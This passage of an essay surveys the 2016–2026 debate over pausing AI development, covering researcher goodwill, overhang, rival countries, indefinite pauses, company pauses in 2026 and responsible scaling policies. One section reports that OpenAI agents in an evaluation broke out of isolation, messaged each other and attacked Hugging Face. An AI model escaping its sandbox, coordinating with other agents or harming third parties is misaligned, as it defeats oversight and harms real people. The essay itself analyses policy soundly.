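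A survey from the same year suggests that the commenter had described researchers' opinions fairly well. Grace and several colleagues received answers from 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, about 21 percent of those they contacted. Some read Stuart Russell's argument that highly advanced AI might be dangerous. About 70 percent of these thought the problem it described was at least moderately important, but more than 60 percent thought working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in AI.

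The community's organisations took care to reassure researchers. When a think tank portrayed people who worried about AI as Luddites, the Future of Life Institute's *Think Tank Dismisses Leading AI Researchers as Luddites* replied that their goal was "not to slow down AI research" but to ensure that it could continue. The institute later published the pause letter. It could fairly say that the technology had changed in the meantime, but researchers who had believed the earlier assurance had some reason to feel misled.

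Timing also mattered to Freitas-Groff (2017), whose *Some Answers about Policy Outreach on Artificial Intelligence* compared working on AI safety then to working on climate change in 1900. He thought it at least plausible that regulating AI so early would do harm, though he saw some achievable goals, such as better coordination among the main developers. If there is little worth asking for, there is no point in annoying anyone by asking. This was a good argument for waiting in 2017, but a much weaker one by the time GPT-4 was released.

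### Alexander's case for keeping the alliance

Scott Alexander gave the objection its best-known form in August 2022, in *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* He began by imagining a "Broader Fossil Fuel Community" in which oil companies and environmentalists attend the same parties and Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. He wrote that AI safety worked the same way. Safety advocates had helped found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and many had friends who worked on making AI more capable. Readers often asked him why the movement did not simply oppose the companies.

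Alexander thought the movement would lose three things if it did. The first was the companies' support for their safety teams, which did good work and received money and access to the latest models. The second was the neutral to positive attitude to safety among AI researchers outside the companies, most of whom were students, academics or open-source contributors. These researchers generally liked AI research, and might come to see safety advocates as Texas oilmen see environmentalists, as a hostile faction out to destroy their way of life. The third was the companies' possible cooperation on temporary measures. One team was trying to get them to agree on a common policy for publishing potentially dangerous results, and Demis Hassabis sometimes said that he might slow DeepMind down as it approached superintelligence.

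A shaming campaign would also do the most damage to the companies that took safety most seriously, because they were the ones that could be shamed. Alexander concluded that the argument for betraying the companies was "pretty slim".

He objected to open hostility, not to regulation. He could imagine a coalition of trade unions, civil libertarians, conservatives who distrusted technology and people who worried about algorithmic fairness. He could also imagine the companies helping to write rules that slowed everybody down, which he disliked as a "sort-of-libertarian" but was prepared to accept. His distinction between hostility and regulation is easy to overlook when people cite the essay against campaigning in general.

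The history he told can also support the opposite conclusion. In the comments on Akash's *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*, one person observed that the leaders in the AI race had all begun as safety-minded companies and that ChatGPT had drawn billions of dollars into AI. Another thought that effective altruists might have to give up their "all-too-close ties to the AI industry". On this view, the alliance was real but had not slowed AI development. It had given the community safety teams and access to models, so the disagreement was largely over whether those benefits outweighed the speed at which AI was being built.

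### Grace's reply

Grace discussed the objection in December 2022, four months after Alexander's essay. She quoted the safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who expected that trying to slow research through regulation would fail and would also make AI researchers see the safety community as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever".

Her main complaint was about the word "defecting", which implies that advocates of a slowdown are betraying researchers, when the researchers do not want to destroy the world either and have no moral right to endanger it. She thought advocates who feared retaliation should say that researchers might punish them, which is a practical worry rather than a moral one. She also thought that talk of betrayal could cause the hostility that advocates feared. A man who describes every evening with his friends as cheating on his partner will eventually upset his partner,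 though there is nothing wrong with seeing friends.

This answers the moral part of the objection but not the practical part, because researchers who feel attacked may refuse to help whether or not their feeling is justified.

One of Grace's two answers to the practical problem was that many people outside the safety community have a stake in AI and could make the case themselves, so nobody could accuse the community of betraying its friends. But researchers might not notice who belonged to which group, and outsiders would argue from their own concerns. A union that wants to protect jobs may support a slowdown without caring whether anyone uses the time for safety research.

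Her other answer was that many researchers already agreed that AI was dangerous. The median researcher in surveys gave a 5 to 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction, and about half of them were more pessimistic than she was. The whole field is therefore unlikely to take concern about extinction as an insult. But researchers who share that concern might still oppose a slowdown, since someone can put the risk at 5 percent, expect great benefits otherwise, and prefer to press on.

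Miles Brundage, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, made a different point in his response to the essay. He thought Grace had grouped very different measures together. Restricting access to computing power, releasing models more carefully and agreeing on best practices did not, in his view, all amount to slowing AI down, and some of this was already happening. He also thought that companies could show much more restraint without seriously compromising their interests, and that safety was short of good ideas and people to carry them out. This is only one employee's opinion, but it suggests that "slow down AI" was a needlessly alarming name for several measures that people inside the companies were willing to discuss.

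### How researchers received the pause letter

The pause letter of March 2023 tested this objection fairly directly, because its signatories asked laboratories to stop work that researchers were proud of. Prominent researchers were among the signatories, so the field was divided from the first day and nobody could present the letter simply as outsiders attacking scientists.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on AI safety at OpenAI, criticized the proposed pause in a blog post at the end of March, *If AI scaling is to be shut down, let it be for a coherent reason*. He asked why the pause should last six months and not six weeks or six years, how anyone would know when it was safe to resume, and whether the same reasoning would have stopped the printing press. He was also puzzled that some signatories had been mocking GPT as unimpressive until about a week earlier.

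Aaronson disagreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky's far more extreme position but found it easier to respect than the open letter's, because its conclusions followed from its premises. He began to understand why the proposed pause was six months long when a colleague in academic AI, who had long doubted predictions of AI doom, explained why he had signed the letter. Academics had been writing papers on ChatGPT's safety problems, and GPT-4 had made their work obsolete within a few months. Aaronson joked that six months was just long enough to get papers into AI conferences, even if it might not save civilisation.

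Aaronson wanted a better argument and does not sound as though he felt attacked. His colleague, who would have been expected to be among the first to take offence, had signed the letter for his own reasons. Others in the community also disagreed about strategy, objecting that the letter would in practice bind only the leading American laboratory.

The reaction the 2016 commenter predicted is easier to find among researchers who did not share the fear of extinction. *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, published by DeepLearning.AI, the education company founded by Andrew Ng, called the letter's premises "sensationalistic and unrealistic". It argued that a pause was unworkable without government intervention, which would be worse for competition and innovation, and that six months would make little difference to a process that would take decades. It also complained that fear of speculative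 risks distracted people from real problems such as bias and job losses. Its tone was firm but not especially angry, and it did not propose to stop cooperating with anyone.

The campaign clearly provoked at least one person into opposition. *Risk of AI deceleration*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is by someone who had long doubted that alignment research could work, because they thought nothing done today would prevent an AI from changing its values later. They had left the subject alone until people began to call and lobby for a pause. This is almost exactly the move from "stupid but I don't care" to "stupid and I care a lot". A single example doesn't show how often this happens.

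### The AI ethics researchers

AI ethics researchers disliked the letter for nearly the opposite reason. They study harms such as discrimination, surveillance and the mistreatment of workers, and many of them wanted tighter control of AI companies. The letter had cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a well-known paper about the risks of large language models. The paper's listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, responded within days that the letter dwelt on hypothetical risks and ignored harm that companies were already causing, such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power. They wanted regulation that would make companies disclose what they had built and answer for it.

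Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, describe the resentments between AI ethics researchers and the AI safety community. Ethics researchers felt that the safety community had more money and better political connections, recruited students more effectively, and had drawn regulators' attention away from present harms. Some had lost jobs or standing for raising those harms, then watched the companies responsible take up the fear of extinction. People in AI safety complained that ethics researchers called them fearmongers or a sect without answering their arguments. But Bristow and colleagues found that the two groups supported many of the same policies and had similar complaints about the companies, including weak accountability and reckless competition.

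The quarrel was several years old by 2023, though the letter's publicity made it more noticeable. The original objection did not fully cover it. Alexander had worried about researchers who liked AI research and did not want anyone to stop it, but the ethics researchers had no such attachment to the companies' plans and objected more to the campaigners' reasons than to restraint. A letter with less about extinction might have pleased them more, but critics like Samin would then have called it evasive.

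### Ngo's two futures

During the September 2023 debate about a pause, *Richard Ngo's Shortform* restated the objection as a choice between two futures for the safety community. In one, the community knows more about the latest models than anyone else, and the brightest young researchers come to it because it is the best place to discuss them. When the public demands regulation, plenty of competent people are ready to staff the new institutions. In the other, the community resembles environmentalism, with wider reach but fewer of the most capable people in the field. Its members abuse visiting researchers, exaggerate the dangers of existing models to win support, and obstruct useful safety research because it might also speed AI up.

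Ngo admitted he was caricaturing both, and he had a conflict of interest because he worked at OpenAI. He thought public advocacy for strong rules could be valuable, and asked campaigners only to look for ways to do it that would drive away fewer researchers.

Some people deliberately chose the second future. *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working in the AGI industry* argued that it was hypocritical to accuse an industry of risking everyone's children while declining to call its employees evil. It said they should be "criticized, stigmatized, ostracized, and punished", since otherwise nobody would believe the warnings. The argument has some merit, because politeness towards people who are supposedly about to kill everyone does look odd. But an employee who feels condemned can quit, ignore the critics or become defensive, and only quitting helps. The plea also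 has little to offer the safety researchers inside the companies, whom Alexander most wanted to keep.

Advocates could campaign without condemning researchers. Six months after the pause letter, its author told Semafor, in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that the companies were driving at full speed towards a cliff in fog because there was so much money just beyond the edge. This description was unflattering, but it blamed the competition more than the people in it, and a worried employee could fully agree with it.

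### What the surveys found

The AI Impacts surveys come closest to measuring whether the campaign changed researchers' minds, because they were conducted both before and after the pause letter. In the summer of 2022, 738 researchers responded, or 17 percent of those contacted. In October 2023, seven months after the letter, 2,778 responded, or about 15 percent. The later survey covered authors from six leading publication venues, up from two in the earlier one.

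The second survey showed no sign that campaigning had turned the field against AI safety, whatever researchers thought of the pause letter. The median chance that respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5 percent in both 2022 and 2023. The share who thought that society should give AI safety research more priority than it did rose from 49 percent in 2016 to 69 percent in 2022, and was 70 percent in 2023.

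This evidence has limits. More than four-fifths of the researchers contacted did not reply, and those most irritated by talk of extinction may have been the least inclined to answer. The change in venues could also have hidden a small fall. Most importantly, the surveys included no question about what researchers thought of the safety community. A researcher can believe that safety research deserves more money and still refuse to work with people who protest outside the office.

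The 2023 survey also asked which speed of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future:

| Preferred speed | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

(The shares add up to slightly more than 100 percent because of rounding.)

About a third of researchers would have preferred slower progress, which does not fit Alexander's comparison with Texas oilmen. But somewhat more would have preferred faster progress, and only one in twenty wanted progress to be much slower. A halt to training the largest models was unpopular in the field, though a sizeable minority supported modest restraint. This supports Brundage's view that the choice of measure mattered, and Ngo's view that advocates could win some of the same benefits while losing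 less goodwill.

The companies' behaviour is further evidence against the objection's more alarming predictions. Two months after the pause letter, the heads of three leading companies signed the extinction statement alongside many safety advocates. The letter evidently had not turned them against the advocates, perhaps partly because it was easy to ignore and did not force any of them to pause.

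Open-source developers reacted more as Alexander had feared. He had counted them among those who felt neutral or positive about safety, but by October 2023 more than a few were backing the openness statement that Mozilla hosted. Licensing and limits on publishing model weights threatened their work far more than a six-month pause at OpenAI would have. The campaign therefore seems to have lost more goodwill over detailed policies, which its quieter members had often written, than over the public letter calling for a pause.

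### The letter from employees

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Two months later, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote an essay on the same theme. Hardly anyone who worried about researchers' goodwill in 2016 or 2022 would have expected such a letter from inside the industry, especially after three years of protests and lobbying.

The 2026 letter refutes the strongest version of the objection, that campaigning would permanently turn researchers against any talk of slowing down. It is weaker evidence against the milder version, that the campaign lost advocates some goodwill they could have used earlier. The signatories had seen three more years of progress, and by 2026 new models had unsettled even an administration that had been contemptuous of AI safety. An engineer who thought the 2023 letter was silly could have signed the later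 one because of the new models, while still resenting the campaigners, who would then deserve neither credit nor blame for the signature.

Readers cannot tell from the number of signatures what proportion of employees agreed or how many had refused. People who fear AI have also been unusually likely to take jobs at companies with safety teams, as Alexander's history of those companies shows, so one would expect researchers there to be persuaded first. The letter is much weaker evidence about academics and open-source developers, who made up most of the field by his account.

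Both sides can find support in who sent it. Grace had said that people other than safety advocates could make the case for slowing down, and employees of AI companies are an especially persuasive group to make it. Alexander had wanted to keep sympathetic people inside the companies and on good terms with the community, and some of them were presumably still there to sign. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require asking the signatories, some of whom were probably still students in 2023, whether they would have signed the pause letter that year and, if not, what had changed.

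## The objection that a pause would increase the danger

Campaigners could keep every researcher's goodwill and still be asking for something harmful. Ben West's Forum debate was mostly about this possibility.

### The debate of September 2023

In *Debate series*, West (2023) announced eleven participants, who would write as individuals and not for their employers. He loosely borrowed the format from Cato Unbound, an online magazine in which invited writers answer each other's essays. The participants included Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups working on AI risk; Nora Belrose of the research group EleutherAI; and Holly Elmore, who was leading protests for a pause. The EA Forum collection of the debate lists posts by nine of the eleven.

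Scott Alexander summarised the debate on Astral Codex Ten. People disagreed about whether a pause could work, whether it would do good if it did, and when it should start and end. He sorted the positions into five groups:

- A simple pause, in which companies stop for six months or some other fixed period.
- A surgical pause, in which the leading companies wait until AI is about to become dangerous and then stop for slightly less time than their lead over careless rivals.
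- A regulatory pause, which lasts until governments have a regulator that can check new models. David Manheim and Thomas Larsen proposed versions of this.
- A total stop, which Bensinger defended.
- No pause, which was Belrose's position.

Most participants posted an essay and left. Much of the real argument took place in the comments under Belrose's.

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose (2023) argued against both partial and worldwide pauses. She thought a worldwide pause was very unlikely, and that a partial one would weaken alignment research, end in a sudden jump in capabilities, and push AI work towards less careful places. If a worldwide pause did succeed, she thought the authority enforcing it might become a permanent tyranny. Her argument is hard to answer because stricter enforcement would prevent more violations but require more of the power she feared.

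### Whether alignment research needs stronger models

Belrose argued that a pause would deprive alignment researchers of the feedback they need. Nobody gets a complex system right on the first attempt, so researchers watch how a model behaves, choose a correction and see whether it works. They can only do this with a model that shows the behaviour they are worried about, and a pause would confine them to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought they could already align pretty well. By "aligned" she meant that a model tries to do what its operator wants, so in her view a successful jailbreak showed that GPT-4 was easy to fool, not that it was misaligned.

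Belrose cited the period before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 as historical evidence. Researchers then had nothing like a general AI to study, so they wrote theory, argued about philosophy and ran a few toy experiments. She thought this work had achieved very little and had left the field with some misleading ideas, and she expected a pause to bring on another such period.

The argument assumes that researchers would soon run out of useful work on existing models. Steven Byrnes, who was weakly against a pause, found this hard to believe. In the comments under Belrose's essay, he said that plenty of helpful alignment work needed no new capabilities, and that his own research did not involve language models. Another commenter pointed out that researchers trying to understand how AI models work internally were still struggling with models the size of GPT-2, released in 2019. Alexander had asked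 a few alignment researchers, who told him they still had plenty of work to do on GPT-4, but he wanted a proper survey.

Belrose conceded that research would not go all the way back to pure theory, but she expected its quality to fall considerably. One researcher who agreed with her said he would value a year of current progress more than ten years of work from before 2018.

Even if she was right about the quality of research, a pause would also hold back the capabilities that make alignment urgent. If a pause cut alignment progress by half and capability progress by nine-tenths, to use made-up figures, researchers would get five times as much alignment work done for each step that AI advances. One commenter added that governments could use the time to write regulations even if alignment research stopped. These replies are much stronger for a pause that actually slows AI than for one that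 other countries ignore.

Much of the disagreement came from differing views of how hard alignment is. Belrose was optimistic because researchers can read and change every number inside a neural network, which nobody can do with the brain of a child or a dog. She expected training to remove a secret plan to kill people, since such a plan would not help a model earn good ratings. Byrnes answered that a billion numbers are not much use to someone who does not know what they mean. Others suspected that training only taught models to play a nicer character. If Belrose is right, extra time adds little safety, and the side effects of a pause matter more.

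Later models have provided evidence for both sides. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reported the following month that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Researchers could hardly have studied this behaviour in GPT-4, so Belrose was right that stronger models reveal new problems. But the attack also harmed a real company, and it is hard to reconcile with her view that alignment was going well.

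### The overhang

An overhang is potential for progress that builds up during a halt and that companies exploit quickly once the halt ends. Jeffrey Heninger, who also wrote the study of environmentalism, illustrated the worry with a hypothetical worldwide five-year ban on progress in AI capabilities. Chips would keep improving during the ban, so when it ended, companies could immediately train models with far more computation than before. Safety researchers would have less time with each generation of models, and society would have less time to get used to them.

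The size of the jump depends on what keeps growing during the halt. Suppose the computation used in the largest training runs normally grows fivefold a year. If everything behind that growth continues during a one-year halt, the first run afterwards could be five times as large as the last one before. But some of the growth would probably stop, because investors have less reason to buy chips when nobody is allowed to train a bigger model. If half the growth on a logarithmic scale stops, the first run would be about 2.2 times as large (the square root of five).

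Belrose used a narrower measure, the computation that a dollar buys, which had doubled about every 2.5 years. On that measure hardware improves 16-fold in ten years. The three assumptions give very different jumps:

| Length of halt | All growth continues | Half the growth stops | Only computation per dollar improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 2.2-fold | 1.5-fold | 1.15-fold |
| One year | 5-fold | 2.2-fold | 1.3-fold |
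| Five years | 3,125-fold | 56-fold | 4-fold |

The 3,125-fold jump is not realistic, because companies would have to keep expanding their computing power at full speed for five years without being allowed to use it for larger training runs. The size of the overhang after a long halt therefore depends more on whether investors keep funding that expansion than on how much chips improve.

Even the largest jump in each row would only bring companies back to where they would have been without the halt. The harm lies in skipping the intermediate models, which researchers could have practised on. Belrose thought that nearly all the risk of catastrophic misalignment came from sudden jumps, but she also argued that progress is gradual by default because extra computation brings sharply diminishing returns. If so, a fivefold increase in computation should not improve a model very much. She could reply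 that even somewhat sudden progress is much riskier than smooth progress, but a one-year halt would still look less alarming than a ten-year one.

An announced end date makes the problem worse. Companies that know a pause will last six months can keep building data centres, collecting data and developing new methods, then use them all to train one large model when it ends. This is a weakness of the fixed-length version of the pause letter's proposal.

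Zach Stein-Perlman agreed that an overhang was a drawback but thought Belrose exaggerated it. In 2023 nobody had spent a billion dollars training a language model, and he took this as a sign that something other than the price of chips was limiting the largest runs. He also expected AI to speed up AI research, so progress might become sudden even without a pause.

His most useful suggestion was to set the limit high. If companies would normally build powerful AI in 2030 with a training run of 10^30 operations, a cap of 10^28 would delay them, but they would still get there eventually through better algorithms and by using more computation to run their models. Nobody would ever have to lift the cap, so there would be no sudden jump in progress. A cap of 10^23, about a two-hundredth of what GPT-4 used, would in his view be easy to evade and would let other countries overtake. He acknowledged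 that choosing the limit is difficult because nobody knows how much computation powerful AI will take.

People who expected disaster soon replied that if dangerous AI was three years away, researchers had no chance of solving alignment in time, whether progress was smooth or came in jumps, so any delay was worth having. The overhang matters most to people who think researchers will probably succeed if progress stays smooth.

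In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, Heninger looked for precedents among technologies that rely on one very important input, as vehicles rely on engines. His short answer was that there were none. This counts against treating rapid catch-up as a general rule, but it does not rule it out for AI. A shipyard with a better engine still has to build the ship, while an AI company that already owns the chips can use them for a larger model within months.

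### Careless rivals and government races

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander described the worry that if America pauses and China does not, America will have given up its lead for nothing. The same worry applies to companies, since those that care most about safety are the most likely to obey a pause and so fall behind.

Belrose described how this might happen. Illegal laboratories in the pausing countries would train models remotely on foreign hardware. The least careful researchers would work for companies abroad, perhaps without leaving home. Other governments would invest heavily to get ahead. As they caught up, voters and politicians in the pausing countries would demand an end to the pause, so it would probably end abruptly and release the overhang.

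The objection assumes that a careless rival is close behind and would not slow down as well. Stein-Perlman thought the time China would need to catch up was crucial, and wished somebody knew how long it was. He expected an American slowdown to slow other countries too, partly because they learned so much from American research and models. The United States could also deny them chips, and perhaps stop its citizens from working for foreign laboratories. He was less concerned about Chinese values than about the number of leading companies, since a few companies can agree to slow down more easily than many.

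A surgical pause is meant to avoid this problem by lasting no longer than the West's lead. If China is two years behind, the West can stop for just under two years and still finish first. But supporters of such a pause have to estimate both how long the lead is and when AI is about to become dangerous, and a mistake about either could ruin the plan. An anonymous researcher at an AI company discussed part of this strategy in the debate while arguing for conditional pauses.

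A treaty would remove the problem of rivals if countries signed it. In the comments under Belrose's essay, Gerald Monroe claimed that nobody had effectively banned a powerful, profitable or militarily useful technology in the past 150 years. Manheim cited as counterexamples the bans on human cloning and on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and several treaties that limited nuclear weapons. Neither ban is a close match, since industry could replace CFCs at some expense and cloning has no obvious military use. The nuclear treaties are closer, but the great powers signed them after building large arsenals. Manheim later said that Monroe had convinced him that a full moratorium would be harder than he had argued, though not nearly as improbable as Monroe thought.

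Alexander argued that pessimism about China is a poor reason not to negotiate. The United States could propose a treaty and sign it only if enough other countries did. That condition would protect its lead, unless the negotiations created so much political momentum that it signed a bad treaty anyway.

If Samin was right that warnings could make governments want AI for themselves, the campaign might start a race. One supporter of the pause movement thought campaigners could reduce the danger by being clear about what kind of power they meant. Nuclear weapons and engineered viruses both do indiscriminate harm, but governments want nuclear weapons because they also deter attack, while a virus deters almost nobody. If politicians thought of superintelligence as more like the virus, they would have less reason to race. But AI also makes a lot of money and has obvious military uses, so the comparison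 will not seem natural to most governments.

By 2025 the American government was talking about a race, but this is weak evidence that campaigners started it. The Trump administration openly scorned safety warnings that year, and AI's commercial success and competition with China gave it enough reason to want to win.

### A pause that never ends

Matthew Barnett was unsure whether a brief pause would do good or harm. He worried more about a long one. He thought there was a 10 to 50 percent chance that society would restrict AI with no fixed end date, and so tightly that advanced systems would arrive more than ten years late.

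He found historical examples of both temporary and lasting restrictions. Scientists soon ended their voluntary 1974 halt to research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The 2014 halt to gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, was also temporary. But a 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests above ground became a treaty in 1963, and bans on human cloning have lasted. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear energy, after the Fukushima accident, was supposed to last three months but became part of a plan to close every reactor. The United States never banned nuclear power, yet its nuclear capacity had stayed roughly flat since 1990, partly because regulators could keep tightening the rules.

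Barnett thought AI would probably follow the longer pattern. If a pause can end only once companies prove that a model is safe, it may never end, because nobody knows how to prove that a model is not hiding its intentions. The overhang also grows with each year of the pause, which makes lifting the pause look riskier.

The examples show that temporary halts can become permanent, but not how often. Barnett chose them as illustrations, and his range of 10 to 50 percent is wide enough to reflect that uncertainty. Many people also think some of the lasting bans were good policy. Few would want to resume atmospheric nuclear tests just because the original moratorium was meant to be short.

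Whether a permanent pause would be bad depends on what AI would otherwise bring. Barnett expected AI to bring enormous wealth and cures for disease and ageing. Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, put the chance that AI would destroy the world at about 20 percent, but thought that a world without AI had a more than 50 percent chance of ending in catastrophe or steep decline within a century. He therefore disliked the idea of never building AI, but remained open to short, carefully designed pauses.

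Barnett also thought that a long pause would become steadily harder to enforce. Based on one estimate of the computation in a human brain, he thought human-level AI might eventually need only about 10^24 operations of training, which cost around $1 million in 2023. The price of computation had halved every two or three years since 1945. Even if an international ban raised the cost of hardware by 1,000 percent, ordinary progress could cancel the increase in about a decade, and better algorithms would reduce the cost further. A country that broke the ban could become immensely rich. To stop everyone, governments would eventually have to watch individual researchers and restrict the spread of ideas, and he doubted that anything short of a global police state could do this for more than a few decades.

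Belrose shared this fear and estimated that a worldwide pause, if it worked, would have a 30 to 40 percent chance of leading to tyranny, compared with a 1 to 2 percent chance of existential catastrophe from failed alignment. On those figures, a pause would create a much larger risk than it removed, even if it eliminated the alignment risk completely. Somebody who accepts her estimate of tyranny but puts the chance of catastrophe from failed alignment at 60 percent could reasonably favor a pause.

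Manheim objected that Belrose had not said what a working pause would look like. An armed world body that controls chip production is very different from an ordinary treaty with inspectors. He noted that governments had largely contained nuclear weapons without creating a world dictatorship, and he struggled to think of treaties that had backfired, though many had achieved less than intended. Belrose accepted that an ordinary treaty might be enough but thought it unlikely.

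Stein-Perlman and Alexander thought the fear of tyranny was misplaced because governments would abandon a pause long before they accepted totalitarian controls. Treaties usually fail because countries do not sign them or do not keep them. Alexander expected public support to collapse as soon as a ban affected people's laptops and gaming computers. Barnett replied to Stein-Perlman that about a quarter of the world's population already lives under closed autocracies, so totalitarian government is not far-fetched. That is true, but a worldwide totalitarian government would require many rival governments to give up their power at once. The early collapse Alexander predicted seems more likely, though it would also release the overhang.

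### Which pause the critics were attacking

Manheim called Belrose's target "a giant straw man" because she attacked a temporary pause in some countries, which he had not proposed. He wanted governments to start monitoring large computing clusters, make clear that existing laws apply to AI, and negotiate an international system of rules. Under his proposal, dangerous models would stay forbidden indefinitely, but developers could go ahead with systems they had shown to be safe.

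Other supporters of a pause also wanted something that would last longer than six months. Bensinger (2023), in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, agreed that large training runs should be paused under a multilateral agreement. Manheim reported that Bensinger would ideally have preferred a full stop. Larsen wanted a licensing agency that could keep approving safe work. Elmore told Alexander that she and PauseAI mostly wanted a long pause, so that alignment research might succeed or, if it could not, people would at least stay alive.

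The complaint is only partly fair. The pause letter called for a temporary halt, and Barnett thought it reasonable to take that at face value. But the letter did not call for a halt in just a few countries.

A better defence of Belrose's argument than the letter was that she was predicting what the campaign would produce. Campaigners do not control what governments do with their demands, so they may ask for a global treaty and get a national law full of loopholes. Manheim could say that his plan was different, but he could not guarantee that anyone would adopt it. After the debate he accepted that a naive pause for a fixed period was more plausible than he had thought. He also concluded that most of the disagreement was about predictions rather than values, which he found encouraging because evidence might eventually settle it.

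Under West's announcement, one commenter complained that the essays treated a pause purely as a way to slow a technical process. Demanding a pause might be worthwhile even if no government granted it, because people who warn of extinction without asking anyone to stop can seem not to mean it. This argument defends the campaign more than the pause, and it would not reassure Belrose, who feared that governments might implement a pause badly.

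### The company pauses of 2026

No government has yet halted frontier training, so the closest test has come from the companies' own pauses. In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing to release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier reinforcement-learning environments. In late September OpenAI paused the training of its latest models again, according to the Associated Press, and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

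These halts are evidence against the idea that competition makes it impossible for a leading company to stop at all. They also suggest that companies can do useful safety work without a stronger model, though the companies that halted already had models far more capable than GPT-4.

Two-week pauses provide almost no evidence about overhang. If training computation grows fivefold a year, two weeks of growth is about 6 percent, too little to notice among the other differences between successive models. Two weeks is also too short to find out whether a careless rival would overtake the companies that paused, and those companies were free to continue much of their other work.

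A legal pause would have to bind companies that did not want to stop. Governments would need to define the forbidden training, have inspectors who could detect it, and find some way of dealing with other countries. OpenAI and Anthropic needed none of this, because they were restraining themselves and could resume whenever they liked.

Like Barnett's indefinite pause, OpenAI's September pause was to end when somebody felt confident about safety, not on a fixed date. But OpenAI judges its own safeguards and falls behind competitors while it waits, so it is tempted to resume too early. A regulator would be tempted to wait too long, because the public would blame it for an accident but hardly notice missing the benefits of a model that nobody had built.

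## Conditional pauses as an alternative demand

Many people who thought an immediate pause would be dangerous preferred a conditional pause, in which an AI company halts only if its model shows specified dangerous abilities and the company lacks the protections to handle them. In 2023 the most developed version of the idea was the responsible scaling policy (RSP), a company's published commitment tying further development to safety measures at set capability levels. Much of the thinking behind it came from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and from ARC Evals, now called METR.

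### How the parts fit together

A conditional pause needs a trigger, a test and required protections. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) uses biological weapons as an example. The trigger is a model that can guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work, and the test is a regular check of whether the company's latest model can do this. If it can, the company must be able to stop users from getting such help and prevent anyone from stealing the model's weights.

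If users could still get help with weapons from a model, the company would have to stop everyone from using it, including its own staff. If thieves could still take the weights, the company would have to secure them as well as it could and stop developing further models with the same ability. A company with protections against both misuse and theft could continue developing and deploying its models.

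METR's other example is a model that can acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new obstacles. Anthropic, which published the first RSP in September 2023, set the trigger at 50 percent success on a list of tasks. Testers had to count anything the model could do after improvements that cost less than 1 percent of the cost of its training. A model that passed would be at ASL-3, the third of Anthropic's AI safety levels. Anthropic would then need enough security that criminals were unlikely to steal the weights and governments could not do so without significant expense.

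The trigger for a conditional pause has to be set well below the level of real danger, because a model can improve a lot between tests. The trigger is also useless if the test misses a dangerous ability or if the company continues development after reaching it.

### Why wait for a dangerous model?

The anonymous AI company researcher who took part in the Forum debate claimed, with moderate to high confidence, that a conditional pause is better than a ban on anything more powerful than GPT-4. A later pause would give safety researchers stronger models to study, and it might last longer because evidence of danger would strengthen the will to stop. More people could also support it, since nobody would have to give up anything they were already doing.

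The researcher admitted that an immediate pause is easier to explain, which matters a lot in a public campaign, where an advocate gets about five words. It is also harder for companies to game, and it cannot come too late. To keep a conditional pause from coming too late, the researcher suggested a very cautious trigger, such as a model passing ten of ARC Evals' tasks. But a more cautious trigger starts the pause sooner, which leaves fewer of the benefits of waiting.

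The researcher also expected overhang and careless rivals to cause less trouble later, partly because AI progress would have slowed by then. Progress has not slowed so far. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capabilities index grew about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before.

David Manheim replied that he and the researcher disagreed less than it seemed. He had proposed a pause starting in two years, and he expected the remaining warning signs to appear sooner, so the researcher's conditional pause might stop development before his would. His main concern was that treaties take years to negotiate, so governments that wait for the trigger before starting talks will be years late.

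Second, the researcher argued with moderate confidence that campaigners should not try to create public pressure for a pause. Persuading companies and policymakers was fine and seemed to be working. But a company facing an angry public would spend its effort on looking safe, and in the extreme case it might replace its safety researchers with compliance and public relations staff. Alignment research was especially vulnerable because the best work is technical and hard to explain.

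Governments might make similar mistakes. Many people in the community had criticised the common method of training models on human ratings of their answers. The researcher suggested that if the public turned against that method, lawmakers might regulate it so heavily that companies would switch to letting AI systems improve themselves, which would be much more dangerous.

The researcher acknowledged that public pressure gets more done, and called this a huge advantage. The researcher's deciding reason was a belief that the best alignment work happens inside the companies. Someone who expects less from company safety teams would have less reason to protect them from the public. Holly Elmore had argued in the debate that outside pressure strengthens reformers on the inside. The researcher agreed that this had worked for other causes, but only where the right policy was fairly simple.

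### The exchange of October 2023

On 14 October Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, published *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). He was glad that people were campaigning for a pause, because they were building public support, but he thought they had no coherent policy to offer. He argued that anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop must have a condition in mind for ending it, and suggested that the campaigners press companies and governments to write that condition into RSPs.

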